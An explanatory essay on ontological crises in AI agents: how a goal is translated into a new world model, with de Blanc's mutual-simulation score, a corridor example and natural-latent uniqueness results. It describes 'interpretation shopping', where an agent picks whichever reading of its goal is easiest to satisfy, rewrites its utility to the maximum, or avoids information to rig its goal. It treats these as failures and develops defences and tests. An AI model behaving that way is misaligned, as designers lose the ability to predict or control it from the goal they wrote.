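# Choosing what an agent's goal means in a new world model without regard to how easily each reading can be satisfied

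## How a goal comes to have several readings, and what a value-blind choice between them is

In decision theory, an artificial agent chooses its actions using a world model and a utility function. The world model, also called an ontology, is the set of states, objects and laws the agent uses to represent its environment and predict what will happen. The utility function, U, assigns each state in the model a number for how good it is according to the agent's goal, so U depends on the model. For example, a function that counts carbon atoms works only while the model has carbon atoms, but an agent that keeps learning may replace its model with a better one that has none.

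At that point the agent's goal has no definite meaning in the new model, and the agent cannot plan until it does. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this an ontological crisis. It gives the example of an agent that was taught classical physics and must keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Temperature depends on how atoms move, but a quantum model may not refer to atoms.

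The remedy is a translation, a map from states of the new model to states of the old one, which lets the agent use U to rate the new states. Often several translations fit, and each yields a somewhat different goal, or reading, from the same utility function. An agent that picks the reading it can satisfy most easily is interpretation shopping. Value-blind selection is a defence against this, in which the agent chooses its translation by how well the two models correspond, without regard to how easily it could satisfy the resulting goal. Neither term is standard, and no single paper sets out the whole defence. Its parts appear in separate work on ontological crises and on agents that learn what to value.

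### An agent told to make diamonds

The standard example comes from Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an entry in a wiki that covers AI alignment. It defines the amount of diamond as the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms. Suppose the programmers know atomic physics but not nuclear physics. Their agent's model lists each atom's type number, which is 6 for carbon, and the atoms it bonds to. U counts the type-6 objects bonded to exactly four other type-6 objects. After some experiments, the agent adopts nuclear physics, and its new model has protons, neutrons and electrons but no type-6 objects for U to count.

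The common-sense answer is that a carbon atom was always a nucleus with six protons. Arbital calls this step "utility rebinding" and says that nobody has even a candidate formula for it. That is slightly too strong, because de Blanc's method of matching two models gives one for small finite models, though he calls it ad hoc.

The agent could try to avoid translating its goal by refusing to give up its old model. Arbital describes an idealised agent that has unlimited computing power but considers only hypotheses built from classical atoms. When this agent sees evidence of nuclei, the simplest explanation left to it is an enormous computer made of atoms that simulates nuclear physics and feeds the results to the agent's webcam. The agent then tries to increase the amount of diamond in the universe outside that computer, and we can't predict what it will do in ours.

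The other way to avoid this problem is to define U over sense data, which stay the same when the model changes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the builders care about the world, and sense data are only a proxy for it. For example, an agent that wants to see pictures of diamonds can hang pictures in front of its own camera.

Most learning doesn't change what a goal means. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) treats the ability to combine freely with new knowledge as a mark of goals. For example, a runner who wants to avoid injury starts stretching after learning that stretching matters. The goal stays the same because "injury" means the same thing before and after the lesson. In an ontological crisis, the new world model lacks the terms in which the goal was stated. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of the problems facing agents that are part of their own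 environment, points out that people keep their values through large changes in their understanding of low-level physics because those values were never about that level. A goal stated in terms of atoms lacks this protection. A crisis can also happen without new physics. According to Arbital, an agent would probably find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it discovered new physics, and that would also unsettle a goal tied to the old representation.

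### Why more than one translation fits

The six-proton answer leaves open whether carbon-14 counts, since it forms the same kinds of bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons. The programmers' definition cannot settle this because nobody who wrote it had heard of neutrons. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, describe the same kind of gap in agents that learn values from examples. The examples may give no information about some dimension, and the agent would have to notice this and ask its operators. Neutron number is such a dimension for the diamond maker.

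Arbital compares the carbon-14 question to the question of whether a chimpanzee is a person. Once a mind turns out to have parts, there are creatures with only some of them. Anyone who redefines "person" in terms of brain regions therefore decides how much those creatures matter, even without meaning to.

A companion entry, Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function*, proposes that, by default, when X turns out to consist of Y, Y inherits X's place in the utility function. People who valued warmth and then learn that heat is the disordered motion of particles should go on valuing warmth and count the motion as warmth. But suppose they had believed that heat was a fluid, caloric, and had come to value the fluid. They could look for whatever in the real world most resembles caloric (electricity, maybe), go back to the feeling of warmth they started from, or give up on warmth. An agent settled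 in any of these positions is consistent and has no wish to move to another, so choosing between them requires some criterion other than coherence.

In de Blanc's notation, the old model is O₀ and the new one is O₁. The utility function U assigns a real number to each state of O₀, and a translation φ maps states of O₁ to states of O₀. Applying φ and then U gives a utility function on O₁, written U∘φ. This composite function is the reading of the goal. De Blanc lets φ be probabilistic, so a new state may correspond to, say, one old state with probability 0.7 and another with probability 0.3. The new state's utility is then the average of the two old states' utilities, weighted by those probabilities.

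### Two rules, and a case where they disagree

A shopper needs to know how easy each reading is. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, supply the quantity: the optimal value of a utility function is the highest expected utility that any policy can reach under it, where a policy is a complete rule for choosing actions. Put the reading U∘φ in the place of the utility function and the result is the attainable value of φ, or V(φ). If Φ is the set of candidate translations and D is some score for how badly the two models fit together under φ, the two rules are:

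```
shopping:      choose φ in Φ to maximise V(φ),
               where V(φ) = sup over policies π of E[ U∘φ | π ]

value-blind:   choose φ in Φ to minimise D(φ; O₀, O₁),
               where V(φ) does not occur in D
```

A small case with invented numbers shows them coming apart. The new model has three kinds of nucleus: carbon-12, heavy carbon (carbon-13 and carbon-14 together) and silicon. The old model has carbon, silicon and a slot for atoms of unknown type. There are three readings of "carbon" on offer:

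- any nucleus with six protons;
- only nuclei with six protons and six neutrons, so that heavy carbon goes into the unknown slot;
- nuclei with fourteen protons, which swaps carbon and silicon.

The last one is far-fetched but has some basis. Silicon atoms also bond to four neighbours, and crystalline silicon has the same arrangement of atoms as diamond.

Suppose the mismatch score compares only one prediction, whether a sample turns to gas when it burns in oxygen. The new model gives this a probability of 0.99 for both kinds of carbon and 0.01 for silicon. The cruder old model gives 0.95 for carbon, 0.05 for silicon and 0.5 for an unknown atom. For each of the three kinds of nucleus, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure, gives how badly the old prediction approximates the new one, with zero meaning they are equal. The score is the sum of these divergences. Sending a nucleus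 to its natural counterpart adds 0.036 bits, sending heavy carbon to the unknown slot adds 0.919, and each nucleus that the swap sends to the wrong element adds 4.199.

The attainable values assume that the agent has 1,000 units of energy. A block of ordinary diamond takes 10 units to make, a block of pure carbon-12 diamond takes 12.5 because the isotopes have to be sorted, and a block of silicon crystal takes 1. Each block that counts as diamond is worth one unit of utility. The last column of the table repeats the calculation with silicon crystal at 50 units of energy per block.

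| Reading of "carbon" | Mismatch D (bits) | Attainable value V, silicon at 1 | Attainable value V, silicon at 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six protons, any neutrons | 0.11 | 100 | 100 |
| Six protons, six neutrons | 0.99 | 80 | 80 |
| Fourteen protons | 12.60 | 1,000 | 20 |

When silicon is easy to get, the shopper decides that "carbon" meant silicon and fills the world with it. The value-blind rule picks six protons with any number of neutrons. The margin depends partly on the scoring. Only about one carbon atom in ninety is heavy, so weighting each nucleus by how common it is would nearly close the gap between the first two rows. No reasonable weighting would make the third row competitive.

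Shopping can do worse than choose silicon. If Φ contains every possible map from O₁ to O₀, one of them sends every new state to the old state with the most diamond. Under that reading, every new state counts as having that much diamond. No other reading can have a higher attainable value, so shopping selects this one or one that ties with it. This follows from the formula alone, but a theorem of Everitt and colleagues is closely related. They show that if an agent can rewrite its own utility function, and scores the future by whatever function it will hold then, it is optimal for the agent to install a function that returns the maximum, 1, for every history. Their example is a chess program that finds a bug in its text interface, uses it to set its utility to 1, and then has no reason to play chess. An agent that shops has less freedom, since it can only adopt goals of the form U∘φ, but a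 large enough Φ includes a goal that gives every state the highest value U can take.

Shopping is a problem because the goal stops constraining the agent. Whatever the agent can most easily bring about becomes what it was told to bring about. The designers can then no longer predict what the agent will do from the goal they wrote. Whether shopping is also irrational is a separate question, and the case for the defence does not depend on the answer.

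### What the rule may be blind to

A rule might be called "blind" because it ignores attainable value, because it ignores the content of U, or because it gives the agent's own actions no influence over the outcome. Only blindness to attainable value defines the defence, and it is easy to assume wrongly that a rule with one of these properties also has another.

De Blanc's score also happens to leave out U. He describes each model with one matrix per action, which gives the probabilities of moving between states, and one matrix that links states to what the agent senses. His score only compares these matrices across the two models, so an agent with the reverse goal, to destroy every diamond it could find, would get the same φ. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) gives a more recent definition that also has no term for what an agent could achieve. It describes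 an ontology as a function that assigns each item a list of numbers, one for each feature, and defines a linear ontology translation as a linear map that turns the new list into the old one for every item. Suppose a diamond sample has ten carbon atoms in the old model, and nine carbon-12 atoms and one carbon-13 atom in the new one. A map that adds the nine and the one gives the old count and satisfies the condition, but a map that keeps only the nine does not.

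Leaving out U is a stronger property than value-blindness, because attainable value is a function of U and a rule can't compute it without U. A value-blind rule can still use U, and there are good reasons to let it. Confusing argon with neon doesn't matter to a diamond maker, so it makes sense to weight translation errors by how much they matter to the goal. Soares and Fallenstein similarly remark that people care whether human-shaped things are really humans but don't much care whether there is a breeze. A rule could also reject any reading that gives every state the same number. This would exclude the reading on which everything is diamond and the one on which nothing is. Arbital argues against the latter kind of conclusion in the case of warmth, where it would mean that nothing is warm. Both rules take U as an input, but they are still value-blind because neither uses the value that the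 best policy could attain.

An agent can also influence the choice of reading through its actions. Suppose the agent never buys a mass spectrometer because it foresees that learning about isotopes would leave it with a more demanding goal. The rule that later chooses φ may not use V at all, but the agent has still influenced the result by controlling the rule's inputs. In the study of agents that learn their goals, a learning process is riggable if the agent's choice of actions can shift the expected outcome, and uninfluenceable if the outcome depends only on facts about the environment. A learning process can therefore be riggable even if it uses a value-blind rule.

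Value can also enter through the world model, often for good reason. Abel and Ho discuss two lines of work, on value-equivalent models and on value-guided construal, in which an agent simplifies its world model but keeps whatever matters to its goal. Someone planning a drive across town can leave out the bike paths, because no car can use them and the route comes out the same. In such cases the goal is fixed before the model is simplified. The same habit becomes risky in an ontological crisis, when the meaning of the goal is still open. An agent that drops neutrons from O₁ because they make no difference to its favourite plan has partly chosen a reading before applying any rule for choosing φ.

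### A test for blindness

A single choice is poor evidence of which rule an agent follows. In the last column of the table, where silicon is expensive, shopping and the value-blind rule lead to the same choice, six protons with any number of neutrons. The shopper can be identified because its choice changed when the price changed.

We can therefore test whether a selection rule is value-blind by changing the agent's costs or resources, such as its energy budget, the price of silicon or how many years it has to work, while holding O₀, O₁, U and the set of candidate translations fixed. A rule that minimises D will choose the same φ each time, apart from ties, because D does not depend on any of these costs or resources. V depends on all of them, so if the chosen φ changes, the rule is taking attainable value into account, either directly or through a proxy.

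The models have to stay fixed because the facts that make a reading easy to satisfy are often facts about how the world works, which also belong in D. Suppose an experimenter changes the laws of a simulated world so that molten silicon no longer forms crystals. The silicon reading becomes much harder to satisfy, but the transition probabilities of O₁ also change. De Blanc's score uses those probabilities, so even a value-blind rule might now choose another translation on structural grounds. A shift in φ after such a change therefore doesn't show whether the rule is value-blind.

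This makes the test harder to run on a realistic agent than on a table of invented numbers, because prices and fuel supplies are part of the world and a good model would include them. The experimenter has to find something that affects V but lies outside both models. In de Blanc's setting, two candidates are the agent's starting state and how heavily it discounts the future, since his matrices record neither. Two agents can have identical O₀ and O₁ but very different attainable values if one starts beside a coal seam and the other in a sandy desert.

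A rule can also pass the test without being value-blind. If silicon crystal takes 5 units of energy instead of 1, the silicon reading is still worth 200 against 100 for ordinary carbon, so the experimenter sees no change in the shopper's choice. A rule that computed attainable value for some standard budget instead of the agent's real one would pass however often the budget was changed, even though it still chose by attainable value. If the rule itself is available, it is better to read it first and check whether D contains V or anything computed from V.

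## Matching two models by mutual simulation

De Blanc gives a rule for choosing φ in enough detail to run on a computer, and he ran it on a small example. Under his rule, each model should be able to simulate the other. To predict what an action does in the new model, the agent should be able to translate its state into the old model, make the prediction there and translate the answer back. The same should work in the opposite direction. The best φ loses the least accuracy in this process.

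### Two models and two maps

The method applies to finite-state models, which have a fixed number of hidden states that the agent does not observe directly. At each step the agent takes an action, and the model moves to a new state with a probability that depends on the action and the previous state. The agent then receives a sensor reading with a probability that depends only on the new state.

A transition matrix Tˣ for each action x and a single output matrix A describe the model completely. Each column of Tˣ gives the probabilities of moving from a given state to each possible next state, and A gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state. Subscripts 0 and 1 mark the old and new models. De Blanc treats the possible actions and sensor readings as fixed features of the agent's body, so they are the same in both models.

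The translation φ is also a matrix, with one column for each new state listing the probabilities of the old states it may correspond to. De Blanc wants φ to meet three requirements:

- It should depend only on the structure of the two models, and not on how anyone has labelled their states.
- If the models are isomorphic, meaning that some one-to-one pairing of their states makes them behave identically, φ should be such a pairing.
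- If the models are nearly isomorphic, φ should nearly be such a pairing.

He concedes that the requirement about isomorphic models may look irrelevant, since an agent gains nothing by swapping its model for an identical one. He includes it to lead up to a second requirement, about nearly isomorphic models, which he supports by arguing that both models should resemble the world they describe, and therefore each other. This is plausible when the old model was roughly right. If it was badly wrong, as the caloric theory of heat was, the two models may not be nearly isomorphic, in which case the second requirement gives no guidance.

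An isomorphism also works backwards, so de Blanc adds a map from old states to new ones. He calls it φ⁻¹, although it need not be an exact inverse of φ, and fits the two maps jointly.

### The score

Computer scientists call two systems bisimilar if each can match every move of the other, so that an outside observer could not tell them apart. Two different world models will rarely pass such a strict test. De Blanc therefore measures how far a pair of maps falls short of it, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

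```
D(φ, φ⁻¹) =   Σₓ KL( T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹ T₀ˣ φ )  +  KL( A₁ ‖ A₀ φ )
            + Σₓ KL( T₀ˣ ‖ φ T₁ˣ φ⁻¹ )  +  KL( A₀ ‖ A₁ φ⁻¹ )
```

The product φ⁻¹ T₀ˣ φ, read from right to left, translates a state of the new model into the old model, applies action x there and translates the result back. The first term compares this roundabout prediction with T₁ˣ, the new model's own prediction. The next term measures how well the old model, reached through φ, predicts the sensor readings. The lower line makes the same two comparisons with the models swapped. For each pair of matrices, KL adds up the divergences between corresponding columns, always treating the model's own matrix as the true distribution and the roundabout one as the approximation.

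The sensor terms here follow de Blanc's prose, where he says A₀φ should be close to A₁ and A₁φ⁻¹ should be close to A₀. His displayed formula instead has φ⁻¹A₀φ and φA₁φ⁻¹. These products are not defined in general, because A₀φ gives sensor readings and φ⁻¹ takes only old states as input.

In a forum thread on Peter de Blanc's paper *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, one reader asked why he had chosen this divergence, which is not symmetric. Swapping the two models, and φ with φ⁻¹, leaves the sum unchanged, but the asymmetry still matters within each term. If the approximation gives zero probability to something that the true distribution allows, the divergence is infinite, however well the two distributions match elsewhere.

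### A corridor with an extra cell

In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can step left or right, and if it walks into an end wall it stays where it is. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so U is 1 for cell 4 and 0 for the others. The agent then learns that the corridor has five cells.

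De Blanc thinks the agent should still go to the right end. With some stretching, he allows, it might stop one step short because the corridor is longer than expected, but any other answer would be counterintuitive. His program started from random maps and improved them by hill climbing, which means making small changes that lower the score. It found several local optima, and the best of ten runs gave this translation:

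| New cell | Old cell under φ | Utility under U∘φ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 (probability 0.503) or 3 (0.496) | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 |

The ends of the new corridor correspond to the ends of the old one, and the extra cell, in the middle, is split about evenly between the two old interior cells. The goal is again to stand at the right end. In the other direction, φ⁻¹ sends old cell 2 to new cell 2 with probability 0.715 and to the middle cell with probability 0.270. It sends old cell 3 to new cell 4 or the middle cell with similar probabilities.

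Suppose the agent is in new cell 2 and steps right, which takes it to new cell 3. The roundabout prediction first translates new cell 2 into old cell 2. A step right there leads to old cell 3, which φ⁻¹ translates into new cell 4 with probability 0.715 and new cell 3 with probability 0.283. Since the correct cell gets a probability of only 0.283, this prediction adds log₂(1/0.283), or 1.82 bits, to the score. A step right from new cell 4 adds nothing, because every stage of that prediction is certain and correct. De Blanc doesn't print the total score, but calculating it from his matrices gives about 9.9 bits.

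φ splits the middle cell between old cells 2 and 3 because neither matches it well alone. If φ sent the middle cell to old cell 2 alone, the old model would predict that one step left brings the agent to the left end, but in the new corridor that step leaves it one cell short. Sending the middle cell to old cell 3 alone would produce the same error for a step right.

De Blanc observes that φφ⁻¹ and φ⁻¹φ are both close to an identity matrix, so the agent can translate a state into the other model and back and nearly recover the original. This is less true of the middle cell, which returns to itself with a probability of only 0.276 and is more likely to come back as cell 2 (0.360) or cell 4 (0.355). The loss does no harm here because U is 0 throughout the interior. If the goal had been to stand in old cell 2, the reading would give new cell 2 a utility of 1 and the middle cell, which the agent's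 designers had never considered, a utility of 0.503.

The correct result depends on what the agent can see. Another possible translation merges new cells 4 and 5 into the old right end and leaves cells 1 to 3 as they were. Its reverse map sends the old right end to new cells 4 and 5 with equal probability, and old cell 3 to new cell 3 with probability 0.75 and new cell 4 with probability 0.25. On the transition terms alone, this translation scores 7.2 bits, which is better than de Blanc's 9.9. With it, the agent would meet its goal in either of the last two cells.

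The sensor terms rule out the merged translation. In new cell 4 the agent sees neither end, but the merged translation predicts with certainty that it sees the right end, so the divergence is infinite. If the sensor erred 1% of the time, with the errors divided evenly between the two wrong readings, that prediction would add only 7.5 bits to the divergence. The merged translation would still have the larger total, about 16 bits compared with 10.

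### The goal comes in last

The score leaves out U, so de Blanc can find the best φ before composing it with U, and the attainable value of the resulting reading can't affect the choice. This follows from his first requirement, that φ depend only on the structure of the two models, because the utility function belongs to neither. De Blanc wanted a systematic way to carry a goal across, and value-blindness was a side effect. He doesn't present it as a defence against interpretation shopping, which his paper never discusses.

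The test for blindness is easy to run in the corridor by changing where the agent starts. Suppose the agent earns one unit of utility for every time step it spends in a goal cell and values each step at 0.9 times the one before. If the nearest goal cell is d steps away and the agent can stay in the goal by pushing against a wall, the attainable value is 0.9ᵈ/(1 − 0.9). The table compares de Blanc's reading with the merged one and with a mirror-image translation that swaps the two ends.

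| Reading of "right end" | Score D (bits) | Attainable value from cell 1 | Attainable value from cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 5 | 9.9 | 6.56 | 9.00 |
| Cells 4 and 5 | infinite | 7.29 | 10.00 |
| Cell 1 | infinite | 10.00 | 7.29 |

A shopper that starts in cell 1 interprets "right end" as the left end and stays where it is. If it starts in cell 4, it chooses the merged reading, under which it is also already at the goal. De Blanc's rule picks cell 5 in both cases. Changing the discount factor instead of the starting cell would not reveal that the shopper picks the easiest reading, because among these three readings the one with the nearest goal cell has the highest value at any discount.

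Runs of this test on de Blanc's program should all use the same random starting maps. Otherwise hill climbing may stop at a different local optimum, which would change φ for a reason unrelated to attainable value.

### Where the method stops

De Blanc says that he wants to start discussion of the subject rather than settle it, and that his method is computationally intractable for large models. A model of thirty yes-or-no facts has about a billion states, so a translation between two such models has about 10¹⁸ entries. The amount of computation is an even bigger problem because he would like programmers to translate the goal into many candidate models before they switch the agent on.

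The fixed sensors may be the more awkward limit, because agents commonly adopt a new model after gaining a new instrument. The instrument gives A₁ rows that A₀ lacks, so the score can no longer be used to compare them. For example, the diamond maker might learn about isotopes from a mass spectrometer, but nothing in its old model predicts what the spectrometer will show. De Blanc leaves this case to others, along with models whose time steps differ in length and models with continuous states.

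The score also favours translations that are close to isomorphisms, but a better model usually draws distinctions that the old one lacked. For example, carbon-14 slowly decays into nitrogen. A model that doesn't distinguish carbon-14 from carbon-12 can't reproduce that prediction under any translation, so even the best possible φ incurs a penalty. This is harmless if the penalty is the same for every candidate, but it becomes a problem when a worse translation can reduce it, perhaps by mapping carbon-14 to some other unstable atom that the old model happened to include.

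### Later methods that match by structure

A homomorphism, unlike an isomorphism, may merge several states of the finer model into one state of the coarser model if they behave alike. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where agents learn by trial and error to collect reward, use homomorphisms to shrink decision problems. *Homomorphic Mappings for Value-Preserving State Aggregation in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) requires merged state-action pairs to agree in their transitions and rewards. *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026) describes such a map as an analogue of bisimulation for state-action pairs.

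The reward condition doesn't help in an ontological crisis, because the new model has no rewards of its own. If we define them as U∘φ, they agree with the old rewards under every φ, so the condition excludes nothing. The transition condition doesn't settle which φ to use for the corridor either. *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* lets a homomorphism rename actions differently in each state. Merging the last two cells then satisfies the transition condition exactly, if a step left from cell 5 counts as a step right in the old corridor. De Blanc's rule excludes that reading through its sensor terms, which these definitions lack.

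Other recent methods match trained neural networks instead of hand-written models. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, and two embedding models generally give the same text unrelated lists. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trains a pair of maps between two such models without data on which lists came from the same text. During training, translated lists had to resemble real lists from the other model, the lists for similar texts had to stay similar, and translating a list to the other model and back had to give nearly the original list. De Blanc noticed this round-trip property in his result but had not made it part of his objective.

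They tested the maps on 20 ordered pairs of models, using batches of 8,192 questions not used in training. In every pair, at least 82% of the translations were closer to the right target than to any other. Accuracy varied far more on unfamiliar kinds of text. Translating from the model GTR to the model E5 was 84% accurate on questions like those used in training, 53% on tweets and 1% on medical records. Training was also unstable, so the team kept the best of several runs. Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, reports a simpler linear method that takes much less computation and is more stable, with accuracy as good or better.

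Jha and colleagues wanted to show that someone who steals a database of embeddings can work out what the original documents contained. They were not considering agents' goals. For an agent with a goal, the result on medical records is the worrying one, because an agent that tries hard to satisfy a translated goal may seek out states unlike those used to fit or check the translation.

Two related methods were not designed for goals either. *Causal Abstraction Learning based on the Semantic Embedding Principle* (D'Acunto, Zennaro and colleagues, 2025) fits a map between a detailed causal model and a coarser one from unmatched samples, also using the Kullback-Leibler divergence. *Identifiable alignment of unpaired representations* (Syrota, Lopez I Serrano and colleagues, 2026) matches two networks by the distances between data points. Distances cannot distinguish between translations that differ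 only by a symmetry of the data, and Xu and Kanan (2026), in *More Data Cannot Break a Symmetry*, found that running the search with 64 times as many restarts did not help.

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* is a purely theoretical paper about goals. It assumes that a linear translation exists from an AI's features to a person's, and that this translation also reproduces the person's beliefs about what they observe, including the mistaken ones. If these assumptions hold, the AI's model can represent whatever the person values, and the AI can learn those values directly in terms of its own features from sufficiently varied feedback, without anyone having to find the translation. This avoids choosing between readings, but the person must still be available to give feedback, whereas de Blanc's method needs only the old utility function.

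The closest experimental counterpart to de Blanc's procedure comes from robotics. *PEARL* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2023) starts with short clips of a robot doing one task, labels that record which of two clips is better, and unlabeled clips of a second task. The method measures how far apart the clips are within each task and finds the matching between tasks that best preserves those distances. It then gives each pair of clips from the second task a weighted average of the labels on the matching pairs from the first. The matching doesn't use the labels, just as fitting φ doesn't use U.

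Across ten pairs of tasks, an average of 74.9% of the transferred labels were correct. Robots trained on these labels with a reward model designed to tolerate wrong labels succeeded in 78.1% of attempts. A standard method that used labels computed from the second task's true reward reached 83.8%. On the eight pairs from one benchmark, PEARL reached 84.0%, while a simpler method that compared clips across tasks directly reached 38.1%.

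So matching structure alone can transfer a goal well enough to train a robot arm. But Liu and colleagues matched two different tasks, such as pressing a button and opening a drawer, rather than two models of the same world. They could also check the result against a known reward for the second task. An agent in an ontological crisis has no such reward, and it would not know which quarter of its labels were wrong.

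Matching raw movements also has drawbacks. PEARL allows the two tasks to have different states, but Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it relies on both having the same set of possible actions. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *PrefO2O* that the matching can also become unreliable when tasks differ a lot. Their method first uses preference labels to learn a common space for clips from different tasks, then does the matching there. It performed as well as or better than methods trained with real human feedback on the new task.

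The matching now uses information about the goal, so the method loses the stronger kind of blindness that de Blanc's score has. It remains value-blind, because the labels record what people prefer and not what the robot could achieve. However, the robot's behaviour can affect which labels it gets next, because the clips of the new task come from its current behaviour and it learns from the labels they receive.

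## Conditions under which only one translation is possible

De Blanc's score ranks the candidate translations, but the second-best may score almost as well as the best. It would be better to find conditions that only one translation meets. The agent would then have only one reading of its goal, so it couldn't choose a reading because it was easy to satisfy, whatever rule it followed.

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove a theorem that gives conditions under which a concept in one model must also be present in another model that makes the same predictions. In *Math for AI Safety*, a survey for mathematicians, Levine (2026) calls the result "a first answer" to the question of whether an alien mind could have concepts that ours cannot express.

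### Mediation and redundancy

A latent variable is a quantity that a model uses to explain observations but that the agent does not observe directly, such as the bias of a die. Wentworth and Lorell consider two agents, Alice and Bob, whose models of the same environment may have different latent variables. They also apply their result to an old scientific theory and its successor, which is closer to an ontological crisis. Below, Λ₀ is a latent variable of the old model, Λ₁ is one of the new model, and X₁ and X₂ are two parts of the world that both models make predictions about. The theorem uses three conditions:

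- Agreement on observables: both models give the same joint probabilities for X₁ and X₂. They may disagree about everything else.
- Mediation: once the latent variable is known, X₁ gives no further information about X₂.
- Redundancy: X₁ alone is enough to work out the latent variable, and so is X₂ alone.

A natural latent is a latent variable that satisfies both mediation and redundancy. The standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium, where X₁ and X₂ are the detailed states of two chunks of the gas some distance apart. Either chunk gives a precise estimate of the temperature, so redundancy holds approximately. Because molecular motion is chaotic, the details of one chunk reveal almost nothing about the other beyond their shared temperature, so mediation also holds approximately.

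The first theorem is that a mediator determines any redundant variable. Suppose that Λ₁ mediates between X₁ and X₂, meaning that they are independent given Λ₁, and that Λ₀ is redundant, meaning that we can calculate it from either X₁ or X₂ alone. For any fixed value of Λ₁, the two calculations of Λ₀ are independent, yet their results always match. Independent quantities can match every time only if neither varies, so Λ₀ has exactly one value for each value of Λ₁, which means Λ₀ = φ(Λ₁) for some function φ.

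The second theorem covers what can be guaranteed before the new model is known. Wentworth and Lorell prove that if Λ₀ mediates between X₁ and X₂, then Λ₀ is natural if and only if it is a function of Λ₁ for every new model that agrees with the old one about X₁ and X₂ and whose latent variable Λ₁ mediates between them. The first theorem shows that being natural is enough. For the converse, they point out that a new model could use X₁ itself as its latent variable, since X₁ trivially mediates between X₁ and X₂. Λ₀ must therefore be a function of X₁ and, by the same argument, of X₂, which together amount to redundancy.

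Readers in the forum discussion of *Natural Latents* pointed out two requirements of this theorem. Λ₀ must translate into every permitted new model, because translating into only one would not show that it is redundant. It must also mediate from the start, because otherwise a constant, which is a function of anything, would meet the conditions.

### Carrying a goal across

*Why Care About Natural Latents?* (2024) connects these results to goals by arguing that people's values take latent variables of their world models as inputs. If an agent's utility function U takes a natural latent Λ₀ as its input, it becomes U(φ(Λ₁)) in the new model. When Λ₁ is also natural, each latent is a function of the other, so a utility function over either one can be rewritten as a utility function over the other.

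The goal can still carry over if Λ₁ contains more than Λ₀, because only Λ₀ has to be natural. This is an advantage over de Blanc's score, which penalises a new model for distinctions the old one lacked.

The theorem also determines which function φ is. Since X₁ determines Λ₀, φ has to send each value of Λ₁ to the value of Λ₀ that goes with the same observations. Any other function would give wrong answers with some positive probability. Suppose the diamond maker cuts a sample in two and tests both halves, and the chemical element is all that the test results have in common. A translation that swaps carbon and silicon would then imply that samples whose atoms have fourteen protons turn to gas when burned. Both models predict otherwise, so that translation is ruled out however cheap silicon is.

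None of the conditions involves U or attainable value, so a rule based on them is value-blind. Mediation and redundancy for Λ₀ concern only the old model, so designers can check them before the new one exists. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists could check in the same way whether a concept is likely to survive in future theories.

This looks like the answer de Blanc wanted for his agent, which has to keep a region at a certain temperature. But the classical and quantum models describe molecules differently, so the detailed states of two chunks can't serve as the shared observables. X₁ and X₂ would have to be something that both models predict, such as the readings of instruments placed in each chunk.

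### Approximate latents leave some choice

Real cases satisfy these conditions only approximately, and the theorem allows for this. It measures the errors in bits of entropy, which is the average uncertainty about a variable. If ε_med is the error in mediation and ε_red the error in redundancy, then:

```
H(Λ₀ | Λ₁)  ≤  ε_med + 2 ε_red
```

The left side is the uncertainty about Λ₀ that remains once Λ₁ is known. In the exact case it is zero.

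In Wentworth and Lorell's example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes the median (whichever of heads or tails came up more often), and then flips it another 1,000 times. She considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches, because the flips are independent once it is known. The median of the first batch is only approximately redundant, with an error of 0.058 bits, because the second batch sometimes has a different median. The theorem implies that the bias determines the median to within about 0.12 bits. This bound is loose, since the remaining uncertainty is about 0.04 bits when calculated directly.

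Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from coins that are almost fair. The median is practically certain if a coin lands heads 90% of the time, but at 51% there is about a one in four chance that most flips in the batch are tails, which leaves more than 0.8 bits of uncertainty.

An agent could exploit this uncertainty by choosing the translation that is easiest to satisfy. Suppose its old goal was for heads to win the batch, and its new model describes coins only by their bias. One reading counts any coin with a bias above 0.50 as a success, and another counts any coin above 0.48. The first disagrees with the median for about 1.3% of coins and the second for about 2.2%, so a rule that accepts any translation with an error below 3% would allow both. An agent that already has a coin with a bias of 0.49 would choose the second and do nothing. Even with approximate uniqueness, the agent therefore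 still needs a value-blind rule, which could be to pick the translation with the smallest error or to use another tie-break that ignores attainable value.

A very small error doesn't guarantee that the choice is harmless either, because the bound is an average over what the model expects to happen, while attainable value depends on what the agent could make happen. Suppose two readings disagree only about a single state with a probability of one in a million. Knowing the utility under one reading then leaves at most about 0.00002 bits of uncertainty about the utility under the other. But if the agent can reach that state whenever it likes, and the state has the highest possible utility under one reading and the lowest under the other, the two attainable values may be very far apart. Wentworth and Lorell don't discuss this, but it follows from measuring error as an average.

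### When the conditions fail

An exact natural latent exists only if some quantity can be determined with certainty from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone, and X₁ and X₂ are independent once it is known. This is rare. According to *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* (2026), generic distributions have no exact natural latent, and neither do non-degenerate Gaussian distributions. *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* (2026) gives the example of two people watching a room through cameras in opposite corners. The contents of the room are supposed to be the natural latent, but with even one percent noise, no exact natural latent exists. In practice, some uncertainty will therefore almost always remain.

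Wentworth and Lorell thought they had proved that whenever a weaker, stochastic kind of natural latent exists, one of the kind described here also exists. This would have made natural latents easier to find, but they withdrew the proof after discovering a fatal flaw.

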